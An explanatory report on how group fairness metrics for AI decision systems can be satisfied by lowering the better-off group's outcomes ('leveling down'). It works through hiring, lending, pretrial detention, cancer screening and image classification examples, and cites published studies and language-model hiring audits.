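# Leveling Down and Lost Advantage in Fairness Evaluation of AI Systems

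## How group fairness is measured

Software now helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a follow-up scan, and evaluators often check whether it treats demographic groups alike. In fair machine learning, the research field behind these checks, the usual approach is to calculate the share of each group that gets a certain result and then compare the shares. Most of the resulting scores depend only on the gap between groups, so a score can improve either because the worse-off group did better or because the better-off group did worse.

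### Four rates from one table

Suppose an employer uses a program to choose which job applicants to interview. A thousand people apply from Group A and a thousand from Group B. Suppose also that the employer somehow learns afterwards which applicants were suited to the job, including those the program rejected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited, invited | 400 | 240 |
| Suited, turned away | 100 | 160 |
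| Unsuited, invited | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuited, turned away | 400 | 540 |
| **Selection rate** (invited ÷ all applicants) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| **Recall**, or true positive rate (suited and invited ÷ all suited) | 400/500 = 80% | 240/400 = 60% |
| **False positive rate** (unsuited and invited ÷ all unsuited) | 100/500 = 20% | 60/600 = 10% |
| **Accuracy** (correct decisions ÷ all decisions) | 800/1,000 = 80% | 780/1,000 = 78% |

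Each of the four percentages is an outcome rate, meaning the share of a group that gets a given result. The program is almost equally accurate for the two groups, but it turns away 40% of the suited people in Group B and only 20% of those in Group A. It is also twice as likely to invite an unsuited applicant from Group A as one from Group B. An evaluator who reported only accuracy would miss these differences.

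### Three definitions of equality

Each standard definition requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. D = 1 means the program invites someone, Y = 1 means the person is suited, and G is the person's group. The vertical bar means "among people with".

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

The employer's program fails, with rates of 50% and 30%. The definition doesn't use Y, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to that omission. An employer could invite qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still pass, as long as the percentages matched. A program that invited exactly the right people could also fail. In the table, 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B are suited, so such a program would leave a ten-point gap. Binns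 (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, calls the measure "blunt" and gives the example of a tool that predicts reoffending. If men reoffend more often than women, requiring the tool to give equal results for both could keep women in prison longer even though they are the lower risk.

Hardt and colleagues proposed looking only at people who merit the good result. Equal opportunity, in their sense, requires equal recall:

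Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

Equalized odds is stricter. It requires equal recall and equal false positive rates together:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The example program fails both, but a flawless program would pass them because it would have 100% recall and no false positives in each group.

In most real cases, a program cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, so someone has to choose between them. A group's selection rate equals its suited share times its recall, plus its unsuited share times its false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same recall *r* and the same false positive rate *f*. Group A's selection rate is then 0.5*r* + 0.5*f* and Group B's is 0.4*r* + 0.6*f*. The difference is 0.1(*r* − *f*), which is zero only if *r* equals *f*, meaning the program invites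 unsuited people as readily as suited ones. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, state the general rule that when groups differ in their share of true positives, no predictor that carries any information about the target can satisfy both measures.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on knowing Y. The table assumed that each person's suitability is known, but employers seldom find out how a rejected applicant would have done. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that learns from the appraisal scores of current employees. If managers have scored women lower than equally capable men, then recall measured against those scores partly measures how closely the model agrees with the managers.

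### From two rates to one number

Real systems almost never achieve exact equality, so evaluators report how far off they are. *FairBalance* (2021), a paper on adjusting training data, uses two common scores. The equal opportunity difference is one group's recall minus the other's, here 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. The average odds difference is the mean of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in recall, here (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel out in this average. If Group B had a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, the two gaps would be +20 and −20, and the score would be zero. Yet suited people in Group B would do worse than suited people in Group A, and unsuited people in Group B would do better than unsuited people in Group A.

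A gap metric is any score computed only from the difference or the ratio between groups' outcome rates. Every such score loses information about the rates themselves. A difference of 20 points could mean 80% against 60%, or 25% against 5%. A ratio distinguishes those two cases (0.75 and 0.2), but it depends on which outcome is counted. If 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B are invited, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6 for invitations and about 0.71 (50/70) for rejections. The difference is 20 points for both.

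The best-known ratio comes from US employment practice. In 1978 four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination. In the text that the EEOC (2024) had in force, the four-fifths rule amounts to this formula:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

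Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a hiring procedure that disadvantages one group more than others. The example program scores 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. It would reach 0.8 if Group B's selection rate rose to 40% or if Group A's fell to 37.5%. The rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, so it covers majority groups too. The 0.8 threshold is only a rule of thumb. A smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count when the numbers are very small. For example, if an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision would make the rates equal.

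The guidelines themselves may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, says they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers toward decisions based on race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Employers may well keep computing the ratio anyway. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reported that experts advise against abandoning adverse-impact analysis.

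### The same file under two names

When Group A and Group B have different selection rates, the rates alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from differences between the applicants and how much may come from how the program treats them. Matched-pair testing isolates the program's treatment. The tester submits the same file twice, changing only the name or the stated group, and records whether the decision changes. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

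Language models suit the method well, because a tester can put thousands of files to them in a day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models. They built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each profile went to the model on its own, together with a real US job posting and an instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. That produced N = 24,024 pairs per model. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named profile got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named one did. Pairs with two identical answers cancel out, so the gap in callback rates is

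gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*)/N percentage points

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, which gives a gap of 100 × 510/24,024 = 2.12 points in favor of White names. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether *b* and *c* differed by more than chance would explain. The test statistic, (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), is about 186 here, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A negative gap means the model favored Black names. Nine of the 13 newer models had a significant gap in that direction, the largest being 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta.

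The method has two advantages over comparing group rates. It doesn't require knowing who was truly suited, because the two files in each pair differ only in the name and so should get the same answer. It also counts the individual decisions that changed with the name. If 700 pairs went one way and 700 went the other, the gap would be zero, but *b* and *c* would each be 700, showing that the name changed the outcome in 1,400 pairs.

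A name-swap test doesn't distinguish pairs in which both profiles are accepted from pairs in which both are rejected. Neither kind adds to the gap, so a model that rejected everyone would pass. Passing also doesn't mean that real applicants from the two groups fare equally well. Hardt and colleagues warn that other features can stand in for a protected attribute that the designer has removed. A program that never reads names will pass every name-swap test, but it can still select 50% of one group and 30% of another based on postcodes or gaps in employment.

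How the tester asks the question also affects the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the four candidates were copies of one file under different names, the models ranked them as ties every time. They also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are poor evidence of indifference to race. When asked openly what such a request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 ranks, an effect at least comparable with any demographic effect in the study. Gao and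 colleagues avoided the problem of side-by-side comparison by showing one profile at a time, but a name is still only one signal of group membership, and it suggests social class as well as race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who tried different cues for the same group across 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue.

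### Detecting a gap and training against it

Debiasing is any change meant to reduce differences in treatment between groups. Engineers can alter the training data, for instance by giving more weight to examples from an underrepresented group. They can alter the training itself by adding a penalty for unequal rates to the quantity that the model learns to minimize. Or they can leave the model unchanged and move its decision thresholds, as Hardt and colleagues do by setting a separate score cutoff for each group. In the employer's case, a lower cutoff for Group B would raise its recall from 60% toward 80%, but would also raise its false positive rate. With language models, engineers can also change the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to disregard race, or find and suppress the patterns of activity inside the model that track race or gender.

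All of these methods need a numerical target, usually one of the gap metrics above, and using a metric as a target changes its purpose. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, distinguish "measures", which describe how unfair a system appears, from "methods", which change the system until the measure improves. Weerts and colleagues connect this distinction with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, an employer who finds recall of 80% in one group and 60% in the other has a reason to look for the cause, which might be skewed appraisals or résumé features that reveal less about one group. If the employer instead tells an algorithm to find the most accurate model with a recall gap under two points, that step is skipped, and any model under the limit qualifies regardless of how the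 two rates changed.

Requiring equality between groups does not by itself exclude useless models. As Hardt and colleagues note, a predictor that gives everybody the same answer automatically satisfies equalized odds. Designers rely on accuracy requirements to exclude such models. This would work in the hiring example, where rejecting all 2,000 applicants is correct only 55% of the time, but it fails when the condition being predicted is rare. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, where a program that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate. The program detects no cancers, but its selection rate, recall and false positive rate are zero in every group, so it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

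## Ways of closing a gap between groups

Most evaluators would notice a program that achieves equality by rejecting everyone. Less extreme changes are harder to spot, because a gap metric doesn't show which group's rate moved.

### Four equal results

Suppose a company's program accepts 80 of the 100 applicants in Group A and 50 of the 100 in Group B. The two groups are equally well qualified, so A's higher rate is an advantage and not a sign of better applications. The company then adjusts the program until the two rates match. The table shows four possible results.

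| Accepted (A, B) | Change in A | Change in B | Total accepted | Difference | Ratio | Highest rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 50 (before) | – | – | 130 | 30 points | 0.63 | 50% |
| 80, 80 | 0 | +30 | 160 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 65, 65 | −15 | +15 | 130 | 0 | 1 | 35% |
| 50, 50 | −30 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 40, 40 | −40 | −10 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

Every adjusted program has a difference of zero and a ratio of 1, so all four get a perfect score on a gap metric. But (80, 80) produces 30 more acceptances than the original program, while (40, 40) produces 50 fewer and leaves Group B worse off than before.

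The reason is simple arithmetic. If ΔA and ΔB are the changes in the two groups' rates, then

new gap = old gap − (ΔB − ΔA)

Any pair of changes with ΔB − ΔA = 30 removes a 30-point gap, and all four results satisfy this condition. Published figures can be ambiguous in the same way. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports a case in which women's recall improved by 20.30 points relative to men's, which closed a 17.32-point gap and left men about three points behind. The 20.30-point figure is a difference between two changes, so by itself it could mean that women's recall rose, that men's fell, or both. The paper therefore plots each group's rate separately and warns that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a gain in welfare.

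A company can also pass a test by narrowing the gap without closing it. With rates of 80 for Group A and 50 for Group B, the program fails the four-fifths rule because the ratio is 0.63. If the company cuts Group A's rate to 60 and keeps Group B's at 50, the ratio rises to 0.83 and the program passes, although twenty people in Group A lose a place and nobody in Group B gains one.

The last column of the table does separate the four results. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares a score based on the gap between groups with one based only on the group that bears the greatest loss. The paper calls the second score Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. If the loss is the rejection rate, then by the Rawlsian score (80, 80) is the best result, (50, 50) is no improvement on the original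 program, and (40, 40) is worse. But this score can also miss a loss, since it gives (80, 65) and (65, 65) the same 35% even though Group A does worse in the second.

### The same score on real data

In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) tested several debiasing methods on 1994 census records, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. A prediction of high income counts as the favorable result. The original model predicted high income for 24.7% of people, and the rate was 26 percentage points higher for men than for women. Because about a third of the people in the data are women, these figures imply rates of roughly 33% for men and 7% for women.

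Two of the methods cut the gap to half a percentage point. One set a separate cutoff for each group and gave 16.7% of people the favorable result, so women's rate roughly doubled and men's roughly halved. The other, called Learning Fair Representations, rewrites each person's data to remove information about gender before training. It gave only 0.5% of people the favorable result, so women did far worse than under the original model. Yet its recall gap was zero, the best of any method on this dataset. Its accuracy of 76.6% was also little sign of the problem, because a program that rejected everyone would have scored about 76%.

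The method doesn't always produce that result, which Goethals and colleagues got using default settings. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tuned several methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness on the same census data. Learning Fair Representations then accepted about 17% of each group, while a method that reverses the model's least certain decisions accepted only about 9%. An organization comparing the two models on accuracy and fairness scores would see little difference, although one accepts nearly twice as many people as the other.

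### Leveling up, transfer and leveling down

Leveling up means closing a gap by improving the worse-off group's outcomes without lowering anyone else's. In the notation above, ΔB is positive and ΔA is zero or more. The change to (80, 80) qualifies, and so would a change to (90, 90).

If ΔA is negative, Group A has a lost advantage, whatever happens to Group B. The loss is a transfer if another group's gain requires it, as when places are limited, and leveling down if nobody else's gain depends on it. These definitions compare each group with its own rate before the adjustment, although other baselines are possible.

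The changes to (50, 50) and (40, 40) are clearly leveling down, because nobody gained. Group B's fall from 50 to 40 is a further loss, but not a lost advantage, since Group B never had one. The change to (65, 65) is less clear, because Group A lost 15 acceptances while Group B gained 15, and the rates alone don't show whether the gain required the loss.

That depends on how many places there are. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, point out that once an organization has used all its places, it can only accept more people from one group by accepting fewer from another. Let *S* be the number of places unused before the change, *G* the number of extra people accepted from Group B, and *L* the number of acceptances Group A loses. Then, if places are the only link between the two groups,

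transfer = *G* − *S*, or zero if that is negative

leveling down = *L* − transfer

With 130 places, none were spare, so all 15 of Group A's losses are a transfer. With 140 places, ten of Group B's gains could have come from unused places, so five of Group A's losses are a transfer and ten are leveling down. If places are unlimited, all 15 are leveling down. The formula uses numbers of people rather than percentage points because groups often differ in size. If Group A had 200 members, losing 15 places would lower its rate by only 7.5 points.

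The census example shows how the two kinds of loss can occur together. For every 1,000 people, the separate cutoffs lowered the number of men who got the favorable result by about 110 and raised the number of women who got it by about 30. Even if each woman's gain had required a man's loss, about 80 of the men's losses would have helped nobody.

When the number of places is fixed, equality can also be the best that a worse-off group can get. Goethals and colleagues prove this for cases where accepting more of a group's members always reduces the harm to that group. An organization that wants to make the worst-off group's position as good as possible can give that group any unused places, then move places to it from a better-off group until the two are level. Once every place is full and the groups are equal, it can't improve the worst-off position any further. With 130 places, that point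 is (65, 65). Goethals and colleagues accept this rebalancing, but they count deliberately leaving places unused as leveling down.

This test is weak because it treats the number of places as fixed, when it is often a choice. A bank can in principle keep lending as long as enough people repay, but in any given month it has a limited sum to lend. A company with 130 places might be able to create 30 more, which would make (80, 80) possible. So whether Group A's loss was "needed" depends partly on whether the evaluator accepts the company's budget as fixed.

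### Two definitions in the literature

Researchers use "leveling down" in narrower and broader senses. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) defines it as enforcing fairness in a way that harms some group and benefits none. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) likewise describe it as a process in which no demographic group benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any loss to a better-off group that is "not causally linked" to an improvement for a worse-off one, even if the worse-off group improved for other reasons.

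The definitions give the same result for (50, 50) and (40, 40), and for (65, 65) when there are only 130 places, because Group B then benefits in a way that depends on Group A's loss. They give different results for (65, 65) when places are unlimited. Group B's gain means this isn't leveling down in the advertising researchers' sense, but Mittelstadt and colleagues would still count Group A's 15 losses, since the company could have accepted 15 more people from Group B without rejecting more people from Group A.

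Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an imagined lung cancer screening system that shows why the broader definition is useful. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses more of their cancers. Its designers first change some of the Black patients it is least sure about from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Some gap remains when they can go no further without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. They could then remove it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which would miss more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

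Taken alone, that last step is leveling down under either definition. But if the designers make both changes at once and report only the start and end, Black patients have benefited overall, so the narrower definition no longer applies. Whether it applies can therefore depend on whether an evaluator looks at each step or at the combined change. The same is true in the acceptance example if a company goes from (80, 50) to (80, 65) and then to (65, 65).

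The narrower definition is much easier to apply, however, because it requires only each group's rate before and after. The broader one also requires knowing what would have happened to Group B if Group A had kept its rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They found declines for better-off groups in two popular fairness toolkits, but said that the declines alone didn't establish leveling down.

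In Baumann's advertising simulations, how the gap closed depended on whether the total number of showings was fixed. The simulated platform had to show a valuable ad, such as one for a job, equally to men and women. When other advertisers were willing to pay much more for women's attention, the platform's most profitable solution was to level down by showing the ad to fewer men and no more women. When it also had to keep the total number of showings at its original level, it transferred showings from men to women.

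### When a lower rate is better

So far a higher rate has meant a better outcome, but the reverse is true of the many systems that decide who gets something unwelcome. Suppose police software wrongly flags 5% of innocent people in Group A and 12% in Group B. Raising Group A's rate to 12% would close the gap by leveling down, even though the rate goes up. Baumann notes the same problem in advertising, where people are better off not seeing an ad for a predatory loan. The definitions still work if the rate counts the people who escape the harm. In the police example, Group A's rate then falls from 95% to 88%.

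Scarcity also works differently for harms. The police could flag fewer people in Group B without flagging more in Group A, because nothing limits how many people can go unflagged. Sparing one group transfers the harm to another only if the organization must select a minimum number of people. For example, if a tax office must audit 1,000 people a year, auditing fewer from one group means auditing more from another.

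A loan can help one borrower by paying for training that leads to a better job, and harm another by leaving them with unmanageable debt. Valdrighi and colleagues measure a group's loss in two ways, counting either every rejection or only rejections of people who would have repaid. The choice can determine whether a group counts as having lost anything. Suppose 20 of the 80 people accepted from Group A would have defaulted, and the lender now rejects 15 of those 20. Group A's acceptance rate drops from 80% to 65%, but all the people who would have repaid still get their loans, and some of the 15 may have been spared bankruptcy. Group A has lost an advantage if the measure is acceptances, but not if it is recall.

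### Losing accuracy at the same selection rate

A group can also lose while its selection rate stays the same, and an evaluator who tracks only selection rates will miss the loss. Suppose 75 of Group A's 100 applicants are suited to a job. The original program accepts 80 people, 70 of them suited. After debiasing, it still accepts 80, but only 60 of them are suited. Ten unsuited applicants have taken the places of ten suited ones, so recall has fallen from 93% to 80% and accuracy from 85% to 65%.

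*Reranking individuals* reports an extreme loss of this type in its census comparison. Goethals and colleagues measured how often each model gave a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The original model did so 81% of the time among women and 83% among men. Learning Fair Representations reduced these figures to 50% and 51%. A different cutoff could have raised the number of people accepted, but the scores barely separated high earners from low earners within either group.

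A group isn't always worse off when accuracy falls. In the screening example, the changes for Black patients reduced accuracy by producing more false alarms, but they also let the system detect cancers it would have missed. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, Black patients gained. An evaluator therefore has to decide which outcome matters before classifying a change in it.

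### Individual reversals behind a group rate

All these definitions describe groups, and a change in a group's rate shows only the net result of individual gains and losses. When Group A's rate falls from 80 to 65, the simplest explanation is that 15 people lost their places, but 35 could have lost places while all 20 people previously rejected gained them. In Group B, a rise from 50 to 65 could mean 15 gains and no losses, or 50 gains and 35 losses. So the change may have reversed the decisions for between 30 and 140 of the 200 applicants. Even in the change to (80, 80), a clear case of leveling up, 20 people in Group A could lose their places to 20 others in the group.

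Reversals of this kind are common in practice. Krco and colleagues compared each debiased model's decisions with those of the original model. On the census data, a method called exponentiated gradient reduction changed the decision for about 19% of people on average. In more than 37% of these changes, a man gained or a woman lost, which did nothing to bring men's and women's rates closer together. Krco and colleagues caution that such changes may still help keep the model accurate.

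Reordering people within a group can also correct an injustice. If the original model's scores undervalue some women more than others, a fair model should rank women differently. Goethals and colleagues show that moving the cutoffs is enough if the scores already rank people correctly within each group. Several of the methods they tested reordered people anyway, without a stated assumption that the original order was wrong.

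Who is affected may also depend largely on chance. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times on the same data. Exponentiated gradient reduction changed about 19% of the census decisions in a typical run, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs.

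## Why fairness methods lower the better-off group's results

A rule that two groups must have equal rates does not specify what that rate should be. Most debiasing methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. That model usually accepts more people from the worse-off group and fewer from the better-off group, even when it could accept more people without turning anyone else away.

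### The cheapest decisions to reverse

Suppose a program scores job applicants from 0 to 1, and the scores are calibrated, so that 60% of the people who score 0.60 are suited to the job. The program makes the most correct decisions if it accepts everyone above 0.50 and rejects everyone below. Groups A and B are the same size, and this cutoff accepts four more people from Group A. To make the two groups' acceptance rates equal, the program has to reverse some of these decisions.

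Rejecting a person who scores 0.45 is correct with probability 0.55, while accepting that person is correct with probability 0.45. Switching from rejection to acceptance therefore lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.10. For any score *p*, the reduction from reversing the decision is |2*p* − 1|, which is small near the cutoff of 0.5 and grows with distance from it.

| Way of closing the gap | Scores of the people affected | Expected correct decisions lost |
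|---|---|---|
| Accept four more from Group B | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Reject four from Group A | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Accept two from Group B and reject two from Group A | 0.45, 0.40 and 0.55, 0.60 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

An algorithm that maximizes accuracy picks the last option, because each group has a few uncertain cases where reversing the decision loses little accuracy. This option gets 0.4 more decisions right, but Group A loses two places and Group B gains two instead of a possible four. If places are unlimited, Group A's losses are leveling down in the broader sense, since Group B's gains didn't depend on them.

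The split between raising one group's rate and lowering the other's depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose Group A has 200 members, with two people at each score, Group B has 100 members, and the gap is four percentage points. Lowering Group A's rate by one point now takes two rejections. The solution with the smallest loss, 0.8, accepts three more people from Group B and rejects two more from Group A, so three of the four points come from raising the smaller group's rate.

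A rule of equal recall, by contrast, favors lowering Group A's recall if both groups have the same number of suited people. Accepting the two people in Group B whose chances of being suited are 0.45 and 0.40 adds an expected 0.85 suited people to that group's acceptances. Rejecting the two in Group A at 0.55 and 0.60 removes an expected 1.15 from theirs. Either change reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.3, so rejecting the Group A pair closes more of the recall gap for the same loss of accuracy.

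### A separate cutoff for each group

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved which decision rules are best under parity requirements, using the detention of defendants before trial as their case. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the harm of detaining one person, expressed as the number of prevented violent crimes that would offset it. Detaining someone then has a net benefit of *p* − *c*, so with no fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone for whom *p* is at least *c*. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule detains everyone whose *p* reaches a cutoff set for their group, and the cutoffs differ between the two requirements.

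Under demographic parity, a court must detain the same share of each group, so it does best to detain the riskiest people in each. Only one share gives the highest value. At that share, detaining slightly more people from every group would bring no net benefit, so the groups' cutoffs, weighted by group size, average to *c*. Unless the cutoffs are equal, one is above *c* and another is below it. The best rule under parity is therefore stricter with one group and more lenient with another than the best rule without it. In the hiring example, the cutoffs of 0.62 for Group A and 0.38 for Group B average 0.50.

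Without that requirement, an employer could ignore Group A when setting Group B's cutoff. Valdrighi and colleagues, who adapt the result, point out that the decision maker's total loss is a sum of separate terms, each of which depends on only one group's cutoff.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends the result to many more fairness scores and measures of benefit. It also shows that the best cutoff for a group can be an upper limit, so the rule selects the people with the lowest scores. Removing group membership from the data doesn't necessarily prevent separate cutoffs, because an algorithm can often infer the group from other features.

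Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the size of the effect from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They assumed that the court would detain 30% of all defendants. With a single cutoff, it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. With demographic parity, it would detain 30% of each group, so the share released would fall from 82% to 70% for white defendants and rise from 60% to 70% for Black defendants. About 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the court would have released under the single cutoff, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9%. With equal false positive rates, these figures would be 14% and 7%.

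White defendants' loss is a transfer here only because the overall detention rate was fixed at 30%. The court could also have reached parity by detaining 18% of each group. That would level up for Black defendants but release more people who go on to commit violent crimes.

### What accuracy ignores in cancer screening

In the lung cancer example that Mittelstadt and colleagues use, designers close the last part of a recall gap by relabeling some white patients as low risk. Some invented scores show how the change that loses the least accuracy can leave cancers undetected. Suppose the system flags anyone with at least a 50% chance of having cancer, and the designers have already flagged the Black patients just below that line. The next Black patient scores 0.40. Flagging that patient finds 0.40 cancers and causes 0.60 false alarms on average, which reduces the expected number of correct predictions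 by 0.20. The designers could instead clear a white patient who scores 0.55. That misses 0.55 cancers and avoids 0.45 false alarms on average, which reduces the expected number of correct predictions by only 0.10.

An algorithm that maximizes accuracy clears the white patient. This closes more of the recall gap with half the loss of accuracy, but more cancers go undetected and no Black patient is better off.

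Part of the problem is that accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Weerts and colleagues give the standard formula for setting a cutoff when errors have different costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, it reduces to

cutoff = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. The system then flags many more people in both groups and misses fewer cancers. But clearing a white patient with a risk of 0.12 adds exactly as much expected harm as flagging a Black patient with a risk of 0.08, so an algorithm that has to equalize the groups will still lower one while raising the other.

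### When moving the cutoffs isn't enough

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same detection rate and the same false positive rate, and setting a separate cutoff for each group can't always achieve that. Suppose a program detects 80% of cancers in Group A and 60% in Group B at a false positive rate of 10%, and also does better for Group A at every other false positive rate between 0% and 100%. Then the only cutoffs that give both groups the same pair of rates are those that flag everyone or no one.

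The method of Hardt and colleagues avoids this by randomizing some decisions. A simple version could lower Group A's recall to 60% by ignoring the scans of two-sevenths of its patients and flagging 10% of those patients at random. Group A's recall would then be (5/7 × 80%) + (2/7 × 10%) = 60%, and its false positive rate would stay at 10%. The actual method randomizes only for people whose scores fall between two cutoffs. Weerts and colleagues object that it sets no limit on the distance between those cutoffs, so in an extreme case everyone in the group could get a random decision.

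The method has to lower Group A's results because it works by changing cutoffs, which determine how a program uses its scores but can't make the scores more informative about Group B. In hiring, wrongly rejecting a suitable person from Group A at least leaves a place for someone else, but missing a cancer in Group A does nothing for Group B.

### Two software toolkits

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two of the free toolkits that organizations often use to reduce gaps, and the better-off group's results fell with both. With Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, they used the Adult dataset, the 1994 census records described earlier, and raised the maximum depth of a decision tree from 4 to 10. This increased the maximum number of categories the tree could sort people into from 16 to 1,024, so it could fit its training data much more closely. With IBM's AI Fairness 360, they used reweighing,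 a method that changes how much each training example counts. The 2023 preprint identifies the data for this second test as German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, in the text but as Adult in a figure caption.

Reweighing lowers the better-off group's results partly by design. It weights each combination of group and outcome so that group and outcome are unrelated in the training data. In the employer's data from the start of this report, 500 of 1,000 people in Group A and 400 of 1,000 in Group B were suited, an average of 450 per group. Each suited person in Group A gets a weight of 450/500 = 0.9, and each suited person in Group B gets 450/400 = 1.125. The model therefore learns from data in which Group A looks less suited than it was and Group B looks more suited.

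### Image classifiers

In all these cases, the worse-off group could gain something. But in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that fairness methods for image recognition often made results worse for both groups. They trained neural networks to recognize 13 features, such as eyeglasses, gray hair and smiling, in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The two groups were people labeled male in the dataset and everyone else. The table compares the ordinary version of the network with five of the seven existing fairness methods they tested. The figures are percentages averaged over the 13 features.

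| Method | Recall, better-off group | Recall, worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unequal recall | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Fair Mixup (trains on blends of the two groups) | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Adversarial training (hides the group from the network) | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Reweighting of examples | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
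| Domain-independent training (separate outputs for each group) | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |

Five of the seven methods lowered recall for both groups. All seven lowered accuracy for the group with the lower accuracy, including the two that raised its recall. The penalty for unequal recall shrank the gap by more than two-thirds, but the network recognized fewer features in both groups.

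Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the way large networks learn. A network with enough capacity can fit its training images almost perfectly. If it finds every smile in the training set, recall is 100% for both groups and a penalty for unequal recall is zero, so the penalty gives the network nothing to correct. A gap appears only on new images. In their analysis, the expected error for a group has three parts:

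error = label noise + bias + variance

Bias is the model's systematic error, and variance is the error from learning on one particular sample of images. When bias and any other sources of error are close to zero, the gap between the groups on new images is roughly the difference between their variances. Measuring that difference requires held-out images, which the network hasn't trained on, and most of the methods didn't use any for this purpose.

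Such methods can still shrink the gap by making the network's predictions worse, because random guesses are equally good for everyone. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that a penalty may do this by adding noise to training, and that unrealistic synthetic images may have the same effect. They didn't establish the cause for each method.

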